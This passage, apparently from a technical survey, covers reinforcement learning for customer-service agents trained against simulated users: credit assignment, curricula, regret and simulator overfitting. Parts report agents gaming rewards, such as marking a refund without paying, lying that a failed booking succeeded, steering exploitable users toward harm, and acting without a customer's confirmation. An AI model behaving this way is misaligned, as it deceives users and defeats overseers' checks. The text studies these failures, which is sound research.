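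The agent also transferred fewer customers to a human. Zhao and colleagues count this as a gain in efficiency, and it may well be one, given how readily other agents gave up on difficult users. But if a transfer almost always means a reward of 0, an agent can also learn not to transfer customers who have good reason to ask for a person.

### Giving credit to single turns

Plain GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage. When Rossi gets both exchanges, the question about other items earns no more credit than a pointless search of the catalogue. Qian and colleagues tried several ways to distribute credit in eight environments they call gyms. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides, then trained them on five of the gyms. Qwen3-32B simulated the user in training, and GPT-4o did so in testing.

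The reward for a whole conversation mattered most. Simply adding up the turn rewards gave the 8-billion agent an average score of 0.508. Discounting later rewards gave it 0.565:

R = Σ_j γ^(j−1) r_j

With their γ of 0.8, a reward of 1 counts as 0.64 if the agent earns it on the third turn, but only 0.33 on the sixth. This favours agents that earn rewards in fewer turns. With discounted conversation scores, giving every turn equal credit worked at least as well on average as two schemes that gave some turns more credit. The researchers ruled out another scheme, which gave each turn its own reward unchanged, because training collapsed. Most useful questions earn no immediate reward, so under that scheme the agent gets no credit for asking them.

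The table shows the 4-billion-parameter agent before and after training with the best settings, and GPT-4o without this training for comparison. Scores in the intention gym can exceed 1 because the agent earns points for each missing detail it uncovers.

| Gym | The agent's job | Trained on? | Before | After | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Learn the user's preferences and book a trip | Yes | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
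| Turtle | Uncover the story behind a riddle | Yes | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Function | Work out a hidden rule for numbers | Yes | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Tau | Complete τ-bench tasks | Yes | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Persuade | Change the user's opinion | Yes | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Intention | Clarify a vague request | No | 1.74 | 1.81 | 1.90 |
| Telepathy | Guess what the user is thinking of | No | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
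| Search | Answer questions with a search engine | No | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Average over all tasks | | | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The average overstates how general the training was. Travel makes up 471 of the 1,010 test tasks and accounts for almost three quarters of the improvement. In the gyms the agent had not trained on, it won 25 of 41 telepathy games, up from 20, and answered one more of the 125 search questions.

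The τ-bench result is weak evidence of skill at customer service. Qian and colleagues kept the benchmark's tasks but made the agent do everything through a single tool, with at most 16 interactions per task. GPT-4o solved only 3% of retail and airline tasks in this setup, compared with about 61% of retail tasks on the original benchmark. An agent that improves from 4% to 20% under these conditions may mostly have learned to operate the new tool.

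Rewards for each turn can also enter the advantage calculation directly. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) sets the size of these rewards by analysing which behaviour separates good conversations from bad ones. On τ-bench's airline tasks, this raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 58.0% to 69.5%, and that of a smaller model from 63.8% to 66.7%, a gain of between one and two of the benchmark's 50 tasks.

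Giving credit to individual turns should matter most when users leave things out, because the agent then depends on asking the right question. *Not Every User Says It All* tests this by hiding parts of the simulated user's messages from the agent. In the hardest setting, each sentence had a 40% chance of being hidden, and the user didn't know which ones were. With plain GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained under these conditions solved 39.2% of τ²-bench retail tasks in the hardest setting, while one trained on complete messages solved 41.2%.

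A prompt that made the agent ask five times as often after information went missing hardly changed its success on booking tasks. But when the researchers replayed conversations from such a point, one request at the right moment recovered far more than a request every time information was missing. The agent can't identify that request from a single score for the whole conversation.

The proposed remedy, STAGPO, applies the reasoning behind persona groups to single turns. Before each action, the agent writes a private note on what the task needs, what is still missing and what it has tried. Training uses these notes to find turns in other conversations on the same task where the agent was in the same situation, and compares what happened next. For example, the customer's travel date might go missing in four conversations. If the two in which the agent asked for it turned out better than the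 two in which it guessed, training adds a bonus for asking on top of the conversation's ordinary advantage. The missing date affects all four conversations equally, so it cancels out of the comparison.

In the hardest setting, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained with STAGPO solved 76.8% of booking tasks, compared with 72.0% for plain GRPO. That 4.8-point difference is smaller than the 6.1-point spread across three runs of one configuration, and the STAGPO agent had also had a short round of fine-tuning first. With a 4-billion-parameter agent, the gain was 6.7 points. UserRL's credit assignment method, which started from the same fine-tuning as STAGPO, reached only 57.9% with the smaller agent and 59.1% with the larger. The choice of credit assignment method clearly matters, but a method that performs best in one set of environments can do worse than plain GRPO in another.

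### Weaker and stronger simulators

Qian and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the simulated user in training because GPT-4o would have cost too much. Training still improved their agents' performance when GPT-4o played the user in testing, which is decent evidence that gains from training with a cheap simulator can carry over to a more capable one.

Qian and colleagues also trained agents with GPT-4o as the user. These agents generally scored higher and learned somewhat faster, but GPT-4o also played the user in the tests. The researchers accept that this match between training and testing probably explains the improvement, yet they conclude that stronger simulators can produce more robust agents. To show that, they would have needed to test both sets of agents with a third simulator.

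A small exploratory experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* gives another reason for doubt. It trained agents with either gpt-oss-20b or the larger gpt-oss-120b as the simulated user. After four passes through the training data, the agents did better with the simulator they had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. Size alone is evidently a poor guide to which simulator is better for training.

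Qian and colleagues also had people play the user in the turtle and telepathy gyms. Both trained agents did better with people than with GPT-4o. The 4-billion-parameter agent won 32 of the 41 telepathy games with people and 25 with GPT-4o, and its turtle score was 0.30 with people and 0.18 with GPT-4o. But the people were five computer science PhD students who sometimes dropped hints where GPT-4o would have said only "yes" or "no", although they had been told not to reveal the answers. One told the agent that an event was in the past, "but not that far". The researchers reasonably see this as a sign that people treat agents as collaborators. No untrained agent played with the students, however, so the test can't show that training improved the agents' performance with them.

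### What simulation costs

A simulated user costs less than a person but takes more computation than a program that checks a sum. Suh and colleagues used eight A100 graphics processors for each training run, which took about three days, or roughly 600 processor-hours. Two processors trained the assistant, a small model with 3 billion parameters or fewer, while two ran the simulated user and four ran the judges. Each run took about 300 steps of 320 conversations, or close to 100,000 conversations in total. The 16 runs behind the main experiments used some 10,000 processor-hours.

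Qian and colleagues estimate up to 4 million requests to the simulator per run, based on about 2,000 tasks, 15 passes, eight attempts and a maximum of 16 turns. With an open model as the user, a run took a day and a half on eight H200 processors. Zhao and colleagues needed far fewer conversations, about 33,000 if every task ran in every pass. They also needed no judges, because the reward came from the database. These savings made it affordable to use GPT-4o as the user.

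Because of the grouping rule, adding personas increases the number of conversations needed. A developer with 2,000 tasks, five personas and eight conversations for every combination would need 80,000 conversations for a single pass, nearly as many as Suh and colleagues used in an entire run.

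## Choosing which simulated users to train against

Every extra persona adds conversations to a training run, so a developer must choose which simulated users are worth the computation. Researchers who train robots in simulation face the same problem with lighting, friction and other physical conditions, and their methods apply fairly directly to simulated users. In the formulas below, s(π, u) is the success rate of agent π with users of type u.

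### Average, worst case and regret

Domain randomisation trains an agent on a random variety of conditions and aims for the highest average success:

average(π) = Σ_u w_u s(π, u)

Here w_u is the share of conversations with users of type u. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 cm without training on any real images. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the model like one more variation.

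This works only if the simulated users vary in the ways real users do. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers usually start by calibrating the simulator to the real system, so that the random versions cover what happens in reality. A thousand personas who all write complete, polite sentences would not cover a customer who answers "ok".

Adversarial training aims for the highest success with the worst user:

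worst(π) = min_u s(π, u)

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats this as a game between two players, a protagonist that tries to maximise the reward and an adversary that tries to minimise it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) points out that the equilibrium of such a game can be prohibitively hard to find. A single adversary may also attack in only one way, so *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) trains several and draws one at random for each rollout. An agent that overfits to one adversary then becomes vulnerable to another.

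In a conversation, the adversary could be a model that writes personas to make the agent fail. It could do this easily by writing a customer who never gives an order number.

Regret removes that option by comparing the agent with the best that any agent could do with the same user, s*(u):

regret(π, u) = s*(u) − s(π, u)

The goal is to minimize the largest regret. If nobody could serve a user, s*(u) and the regret are both zero, however badly the agent does.

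But developers don't know s*(u). *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. In its method, PAIRED, an adversary builds mazes, both agents try to solve them, and the adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. An unsolvable maze gives the adversary no reward. Because the antagonist scores higher when it finishes quickly, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

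Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on human-designed mazes. Agents trained with PAIRED solved one, called Labyrinth, in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained against a worst-case adversary and none for those trained on random mazes. In another experiment, a worst-case adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once it was allowed to push at full strength, it made the task unsolvable, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

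PAIRED would need a change before it could choose simulated users. To reduce noise, it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. This works for mazes, where the result depends mostly on skill, but the result of a conversation also depends on luck. Suppose both agents succeed 20% of the time with a certain user and get eight attempts each. At least one of the antagonist's attempts will succeed 83% of the time, so the estimated regret averages 0.63 (0.83 minus 0.20), even though the agents are equally good. The adversary would therefore learn to write erratic users. Comparing the two averages would fix this, but running the antagonist's conversations would still roughly double the computation.

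### Two agents and three users

A small example shows how much the choice of objective matters. A shop has cooperative customers, impatient customers, and a few impossible ones who never say which order they mean. It can choose between two agents:

| User | Share of customers | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds | Best achievable | A's regret | B's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
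| Impatient | 9% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Impossible | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average success, A is better:

A: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.846

B: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.774

B is better on regret, because its largest regret is 0.1 and A's is 0.3. They tie on worst-case score, because both score 0 with the impossible customers. If the developer removed that 1%, the worst-case score would be 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so a single broken persona is enough to make the worst-case objective useless.

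The shop would probably be right to deploy A. Out of 1,000 customers, B would serve 18 more of the impatient ones but 90 fewer of the cooperative ones. That conclusion depends on the share of each type of customer, which developers are guessing if they take it from a simulator. B would serve more customers than A if impatient customers made up more than a third.

Regret is more useful for deciding what A should practise. All of A's room for improvement is with impatient customers. If training closed that gap without harming A's results with the rest, A would succeed with 873 of every 1,000 customers instead of 846. Average success alone doesn't show where A can improve, because an agent that scores 0.4 with some users might already be doing as well as any agent could.

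### Users can be too hard to learn from

Group-based methods such as GRPO impose a limit of their own, because an agent learns from a group only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

P(mixed) = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

With eight attempts per group and a 50% success rate, about 99% of groups are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. With a 5% success rate, only about 34% are mixed, so the developer has to run about 24 conversations for each useful group instead of about eight. Training against users who are too easy is just as wasteful, since a 95% success rate also makes only about 34% of groups mixed.

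The useful groups, which mix successes and failures, are also less reliable when success is rare. At a 5% success rate, about five in six of these groups contain exactly one success, which has an outsized effect on the update. If the agent succeeded by guessing an order number, training will strongly encourage guessing.

In the example, A would get mixed results in 57% of its groups with cooperative customers, 98% with impatient ones and none with impossible ones. Here the share of mixed groups identifies the same users as regret does, and it is much easier to measure. But the two measures differ for a simulated user that hangs up at random in half of its conversations. Such a user produces mixed groups almost every time, but the agent can't learn anything from it.

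### Raising the difficulty gradually

A curriculum keeps the agent near the middle of this range by starting with easy examples and making them harder as it improves. A simpler alternative is to filter out tasks that are currently too easy or too hard. *MATCH* (2026) criticises filtering with fixed cut-offs, because examples that suited a weak agent stop being informative once the agent is stronger.

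*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUSTEE, a system that adjusts the difficulty of both the simulated user and the task to the agent's performance. An 8-billion-parameter model generates the tasks, simulates the user and the tools, and gives the result a reward of −1, 0 or 1. A difficulty level between 1 and 100 rises by 3 if a batch's average reward is above 0.5 and falls by 3 if it is below 0. As the level rises, the user goes from expert to beginner to novice, and the opening request becomes more ambiguous. The tasks also involve more tools and longer conversations, the agent gets vaguer instructions, and the scoring becomes stricter.

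They trained Qwen3-8B this way, then repeated the training with one part of the curriculum fixed at its hardest setting. The table shows scores on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.88 |
| Full curriculum | 46.38 |
| User always at the hardest setting | 32.75 |
| Number of tools always at the hardest setting | 27.38 |
| Everything always at the hardest setting | 41.50 |

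Training with the most difficult users from the start left the agent 7 points worse than no training. This fits the argument about mixed groups, but the last row doesn't. There, making everything else as hard as possible too brought the score back above the untrained model's, which should not happen if users who are too hard do so much damage. The results may be noisy, or the parts of the curriculum may interact in ways the experiment doesn't explain.

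The leaderboard also measures tool use, so these scores don't show whether the agent got better at helping novices. On τ²-bench, where the agent had to talk to a simulated customer, the full curriculum raised success by only 1.8 to 2.6 points in each domain.

### Hiding part of what the user says

*Not Every User Says It All* is the most direct test of whether agents should be trained with difficult users, because it changes one thing at a time. Prompting a simulator to be vague may also change the simulated user's goal or behaviour. Replacing the simulator with a weaker model has the same problem, and the researchers' comparison of two sizes of gpt-oss gave no stable ranking.

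The researchers therefore leave the simulated user unchanged and use a program to replace sentences in its replies with the word "inaudible" before they reach the agent. The program replaces each sentence with a probability of 0, 20 or 40%, but never alters the opening message. For example, a customer might say in a later message that they want to return a water bottle, give the order number and request a refund to the original card. If the sentence with the order number is replaced, the agent has to ask for the number or find it through the customer's account. The simulated user's copy of the conversation still includes that sentence and doesn't show that the agent missed it.

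They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 2 billion parameters, on 80 retail tasks from τ²-bench and 120 tasks that involve booking restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. Some agents always received complete messages, and others always received messages with 20% or 40% of the sentences hidden. A mixed schedule rotated among 0, 20 and 40%, and a curriculum raised the rate steadily from 0 to 40% over eight passes. The table gives success rates in per cent on other tasks, with 40% of sentences hidden.

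| Sentences hidden in training | Retail, 4B | Booking, 4B | Retail, 2B | Booking, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.0 | 69.0 | 30.7 | 40.7 |
| None | 41.2 | 74.6 | 33.3 | 63.7 |
| 20% | 40.2 | 77.1 | 26.5 | 66.8 |
| 40% | 39.2 | 74.8 | 38.9 | 62.1 |
| Rotating | 43.1 | 77.8 | 33.3 | 52.0 |
| Rising | 42.2 | 75.4 | 34.3 | 62.9 |

Hiding sentences lowered every agent's score. The larger retail agent trained on complete messages fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. Training with hidden sentences did not reliably make up for the loss. It helped by more than two standard errors in only one comparison, where the smaller booking agent trained and tested at a 20% hiding rate gained 5.7 points, and that gain was within the spread between identical training runs. When tested on complete messages, the larger retail agents trained at a fixed 20% or 40% rate scored 7 to 9 points below the one trained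 without hiding.

The abstract's conclusion that "training with them does not help" is slightly stronger than the data support. All four of the larger booking agents that practised with hidden sentences scored 0.2 to 3.2 points higher in the hardest test than the one that hadn't. These were single runs, so the experiment can't distinguish a real benefit of that size from chance. The results do make it unlikely that the practice recovers most of the loss, at least for the larger agents.

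A better explanation for the result than the mixed-group argument is that the agents already knew to ask for missing details. In retail conversations where a detail such as an order number or email address went missing, the agent asked for it 76% of the time, and 94% of those gaps closed. The researchers estimate that lost details of this kind account for only about one of the 12.7 points the retail agent lost. The mixed-group argument doesn't explain the result because, at a success rate of 39%, about 98% of groups of eight would be mixed if all tasks were equally hard.

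In the replayed booking conversations, restoring the hidden text raised the reward by 11.0 points. The most effective single request, a well-timed one to repeat that text, recovered 41% of the gain. Telling the agent which booking details were missing recovered 14%. A later audit found labelling errors at 45 of the 150 points where the replays began. On the other 105, a single request recovered only 25%, so much of the loss remains unexplained.

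Success rates also don't show whether an agent acts without the customer's confirmation. When the customer's "yes" went missing, the untrained 4-billion-parameter agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead anyway 18% of the time. After training on complete messages, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward checks only the final database, and the simulated customer nearly always agrees, so the agent lost no reward by skipping the confirmation. Its success rate with customers on a bad line is as good as any other agent's, but it could make a change that a real customer had refused.

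### Why this conflicts with the case for hard users

Other experiments found that difficult users do help. PPol's varied users produced small gains, and the difficult users from Shim and colleagues produced larger ones, mostly on requests for unavailable services. The results probably differ because those requests require a response that agents never need with cooperative customers. When a user hides an order number, the agent needs to ask for it, which the agents in *Not Every User Says It All* had already learned to do.

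If this is right, a developer should select users who require behaviour that the current training users never bring out, rather than selecting for difficulty. Such users can be useful even if they barely lower the success rate.

The training method also matters. With STAGPO, which assigns credit to individual turns, the smaller booking agent solved 76.8% of tasks in the hardest test after training on messages with sentences hidden, and 72.9% after training on complete messages. All three runs with hidden sentences beat both runs without. For the larger agent, the difference was only 0.7 points, based on single runs. Plain GRPO may therefore explain some of the original failure, but training with difficult users doesn't give a large advantage even with better credit assignment.

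The negative result may not generalize far. The agents were small, and the same simulator played the user in training and testing. Most importantly, a random gap with a visible marker is an unusual kind of difficulty. Someone who forgets to mention the thermostat leaves no sign that anything is missing, and a sceptical customer withholds details that feel risky to share rather than a random 40% of sentences. The experiment provides little evidence about either case, but it is good evidence against the simpler idea that making any simulated user harder to deal with will make the agent more robust.

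### Users who run out of patience

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of difficulty. An assistant asked the user about the picture they wanted, then wrote a description of it for an image generator. The researchers started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into a short request. The simulated user knew the full description but was told to answer only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

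Patient simulated users answered every question. Impatient ones answered p questions and then wanted their picture, with p drawn from

P(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^α

where B is the maximum number of questions and b runs from 1 to B. The researchers set α to 1.5, which makes users more likely to quit later in the conversation than at the start. With a maximum of ten questions, 3% of users stop after one answer, 35% have stopped by the fifth, and 15% answer all ten. The average is about six and a half. All 32 conversations in a training group got the same p, for the same reason that a group should share a persona.

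The researchers expected impatient users to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. The table shows the percentage of missing details that each assistant recovered when it could ask one question per missing detail.

| Assistant | With patient users | With impatient users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with patient users | 78.2 | 69.1 |
| Trained with impatient users | 76.4 | 65.9 |

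The untrained model recovered 27.7% with patient users, so training helped a lot. But the assistant trained with impatient users had no advantage, even when tested with impatient users. This may be partly because the reward counted every missing detail equally, so the assistant gained nothing by asking about the main subject of the picture before the colour of the sky. Training with impatient users can teach an agent to ask the most important questions first only if the reward gives more weight to important details.

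### What the patience model missed

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered trial in which 76 people completed 456 rounds, half with the untrained model and half with the assistant trained on patient users. Participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. A bonus for good results gave them a reason not to stop at once.

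The trained assistant produced better matches. A common way to compare two images is to convert each into a list of numbers and measure how closely the lists agree, with 1 being a perfect match. By this measure, the trained assistant's questions raised the similarity between the generated picture and the photograph by 0.0160, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained model. The gain is small, but the trained assistant also did better in all four comparisons between texts and images. The researchers did not measure whether participants liked the pictures better. They also did not include the assistant trained with impatient users, so the trial can't show which kind of simulated user better prepares an assistant for real people.

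Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the untrained one. The patience model could not have predicted this difference, because it fixes the number of answers before the conversation starts, so the simulated user gives up at the same point however useful the assistant's questions are.

Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. It's also possible that the trained assistant wore them out. After adjustment for differences between rounds, its questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained model's, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Whole conversations averaged 267 words with the trained assistant and 195 with the untrained model, although rounds with the trained assistant were about a minute and a half shorter. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations,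 but in both, people's patience depends on what the assistant does.

The model applies the same penalty to a question whether it has five words or fifty. An assistant that trains with such users can ask about several things at once without an extra penalty, and its questions did get longer in simulation. A more realistic user would lose patience with long or pointless questions and keep going while something important remained unsaid. The simulator already tracks which details the user hasn't mentioned, and Pranav M R and colleagues propose using this information to model the second behavior. The impatient users from Shim and colleagues partly model the first, because their temper depends on the agent's failures and delays.

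## How agents overfit to a simulator

Agents were overfitting to simulated users long before language models played those users. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) showed that a booking system could learn to rely on one simulated caller's peculiarities and then do badly with another.

### Booking systems and simulated callers

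Schatzmann and colleagues built three simulators from 697 recorded conversations between people and travel-booking systems. The simulators didn't write sentences. They chose moves such as "give the destination", and the booking system had to obtain and confirm the origin, destination, date and time of a flight. The simplest simulator, the bigram model, looked only at the system's last move and drew its reply from

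p(user's move | system's last move)

It took these probabilities from the recordings. The Levin model added some conventions of dialogue, and the Pietquin model also gave the caller a goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction.

Reinforcement learning then produced one booking strategy per simulator. A strategy earned 25 points for each detail it obtained and 25 more for confirming it, and lost a point for every move. The strategy trained on the bigram caller averaged 129.9 points with that caller but only 62.9 with the Pietquin caller. For comparison, the best hand-written system had averaged 108.2 with real people.

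The bigram model's treatment of implicit confirmations explains much of the drop. A booking system confirms a detail implicitly when it mentions the detail in passing ("a flight to London"), often alongside a question. The recordings contained replies to such turns, but the bigram model couldn't learn that a mention alone needs no reply, so it kept replying to them. The strategy therefore spent many turns only mentioning details the system already had. The Pietquin caller usually said nothing, and the system lost points while it waited.

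Strategies trained with the two better simulators still did well with the bigram caller, which Schatzmann and colleagues take as a sign that a good simulator teaches skills that carry over. But all three strategies asked for too much at once. Each opened by asking for all four details, and on average they requested more than 90% of the missing details in each turn, compared with 24 to 43% for the hand-written systems. Testing on a second simulator reveals a fault like this only if that simulator reacts to it differently from the first, and none of the simulated callers reacted badly. Real callers might have answered only in part or hung up.

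### Partners who learn each other's habits

An agent can also overfit to a partner who plays extremely well. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it for a shared reward. Some agents trained with copies of themselves, some in a population of agents that were all learning at once, and some mostly with a simple human model that imitated people's moves in recorded games.

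Carroll and colleagues then paired every agent with a second human model, built from different recordings. The agents trained only with other AI agents did very well with their usual partners and much worse with this model. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there while its partner filled the bottom one. In another, agents relied on everyone circling the counter in one direction and kept colliding with partners who went the other way.

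An agent's expectations about how the other player will act do less harm in a competitive game, because an opponent who plays worse than expected makes winning easier. In a cooperative game, an unexpected move hurts both players. Customer service is mostly cooperative, since the customer and the agent usually both want the exchange to succeed.

Sixty people then played with the agents. Those trained with a human model scored significantly higher overall, but the advantage was smaller than in simulation and appeared in only three of the five kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to adapt to the other agents' behavior, which the human model couldn't do. A shop can't rely on customers to adapt this way, because a customer with one return to make has little time to learn how the agent behaves.

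The human models also had weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues built two by the same method, but an agent that planned nearly perfect moves for one got stuck in loops with the other.

### A definition and three similar problems

In practice, an agent is overfitting to its simulator when its success rises with the training simulator but stalls or falls with held-out ones. If π_0 is the agent before training and π_k the agent after k steps, a simple measure is

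overfitting = [s(π_k, u_train) − s(π_0, u_train)] − [s(π_k, u_held) − s(π_0, u_held)]

Suppose training raises success from 50% to 70% with the training simulator and from 42% to 45% with a held-out one. The gains are 20 and 3 points, so the measure of overfitting is 17 points. Comparing only the final scores would overstate it at 25 points, because 8 of those points were there before training, when the held-out user was already harder to serve.

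A falling score with the held-out simulator is stronger evidence of overfitting than a score that stops rising. The score may stop rising because the agent already does about as well with that simulated user as any agent could.

Other problems can also raise an agent's score without making it more useful:

| What the agent has learned | Example | What to change in the test |
|---|---|---|
| To suit the simulator | It asks for five details in one message because simulated customers always supply all five | The simulator |
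| To exploit the reward check | It marks an order "refunded" without sending the money because the check reads only the order's status | The check |
| To please a biased judge | It apologises at length before every answer because the judge rewards apologies | The judge |
| To remember the tasks | It orders Rossi the keyboard with no backlight without asking what he wants | The tasks |

Testing an agent with a held-out simulator detects only overfitting to the training simulator. The false refund would score just as well with any simulated customer, and an agent that has memorized Rossi's order would succeed whichever model played him.

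Changing the judge can prevent overfitting as well as detect it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains a simulator to sound human by rewarding it when a second model, the discriminator, fails to distinguish its conversations from real ones. When the discriminator was trained only once, the simulator learned to exploit its errors, and the conversations became easier to distinguish from real ones. Retraining the discriminator during the simulator's training prevented this. An agent trained with a fixed judge could learn to exploit that judge's errors in the same way.

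### When the user's approval is the reward

The problems overlap when the simulated user also provides the reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the tool call and tended to rate the agent badly if it admitted the failure. The agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should travel at all, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

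An agent that learns to claim a booking succeeded when the tool call failed isn't necessarily overfitting to the simulator. Real customers can't see the failed call either, and may well thank the agent for the false good news. A held-out simulator that can't see tool calls could also reward the lie, so the developer would need to check the booking records.

Williams and colleagues also found that agents can learn to treat users differently. In conversations resembling therapy, most simulated users rated sound advice highly, but a minority gave high ratings when the agent encouraged harmful behaviour. The users' background descriptions suggested who was independent and who was easily led. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the agent learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else appropriately. It could recognise them even if their descriptions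 didn't call them gullible.

Such behaviour is hard to see in averages. If an agent mistreats every member of a 2% minority and nobody else, its overall failure rate rises by only 2 percentage points. The agent trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had a language model filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, the agent stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed. In its private reasoning, the agent usually justified harmful replies as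 good for the user, so the reasoning was not a dependable warning.

The same behaviours emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But Williams and colleagues designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, and each conversation had only one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable. They didn't test the agents on real people, partly for ethical reasons. They point instead to work by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on feedback from human evaluators learned to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions.

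### LOGIGEN's predictable customer

Rewarding the agent for the final state of the database removes the incentive to flatter the user, but the agent can still overfit to how the simulated user talks. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. It generates training tasks for customer-service agents, along with databases that reject any change the written policy forbids. The reward depends on how close the agent brings the database to its target state, not on a judge's opinion. Zeng and colleagues then tested the agents on τ²-bench, which has separate tasks.

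Their experiment varied the temperature of the simulator, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. The model gives every possible next token i a score z_i, and the probability of choosing it is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1.0, the model picks the less likely token 27% of the time. At 0.1, it picks that token about once in 22,000 attempts. A low-temperature customer therefore gives nearly the same answer whenever the agent asks the same question in the same situation.

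Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two reinforcement learning runs, without fine-tuning it first. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, at a temperature of 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. During training, they tested both agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1, which was not used in training.

The agent with the predictable customer earned higher training rewards, and earned them sooner. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, this agent's retail score rose until about step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, but when DeepSeek-V3.2 did, the score stayed high throughout. The agent trained at the higher temperature earned lower training rewards, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or kept rising and eventually passed the other agent's.

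The higher training rewards are weak evidence of overfitting, although Zeng and colleagues treat them as a sign of it. An agent can learn faster from a predictable customer because luck has less effect on its rewards. The drop in the agent's score when GPT-4.1 played the customer is much better evidence, because the agent kept its score on the same benchmark with DeepSeek-V3.2 in that role. Some of what the agent had learned evidently depended on which model played the customer.

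The experiment doesn't show what that was. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent phrased its questions to draw hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, but they show no conversations in which this happens. They also present the results only as curves and report no repeated runs, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to chance. They varied only the temperature, used a single held-out simulator and didn't test the agents with people.

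Their main training runs used a temperature of 1.0. The experiment shows that making a simulator unusually predictable can do harm, but not that training with an ordinary simulator leads to the same fall, and the run at 1.0 is mildly reassuring on that point. Qian and colleagues' agents, which trained with Qwen3-32B as the user, also improved when GPT-4o played the user.

But those agents may not have trained long enough to show a late decline. Zeng and colleagues' main runs used batches of 64 with eight conversations per task. If the temperature experiment also used 64 tasks per step, retail performance peaked after more than 300,000 conversations. That is about three times as many as in one of Suh and colleagues' runs, and nine times as many as Zhao and colleagues used. Zeng and colleagues' main runs also had no KL penalty to keep the agent close to its starting version.

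The same caution applies to LOGIGEN's best-known result. Its 32-billion-parameter agent solved 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7% for the original model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. In the same comparison, GPT-4.1 played the customer for Zhao and colleagues' agents. The gain is so large that overfitting probably doesn't explain most of it, but the score may be somewhat lower with other simulators.

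### Raising the temperature

Zeng and colleagues' result makes a temperature of 1.0 a sensible default. It adds no overhead, and it keeps the agent from relying on one exact reply. But the simulator still produces each kind of reply at its usual rate. If it rarely writes a bare "ok", the agent will see a few in training, but far fewer than it would get from real users.

A higher sampling temperature would make both rare replies and nonsense more common. If a simulated customer gives the wrong order number because the model happened to sample an unlikely token, that adds variety but teaches the agent nothing about people.

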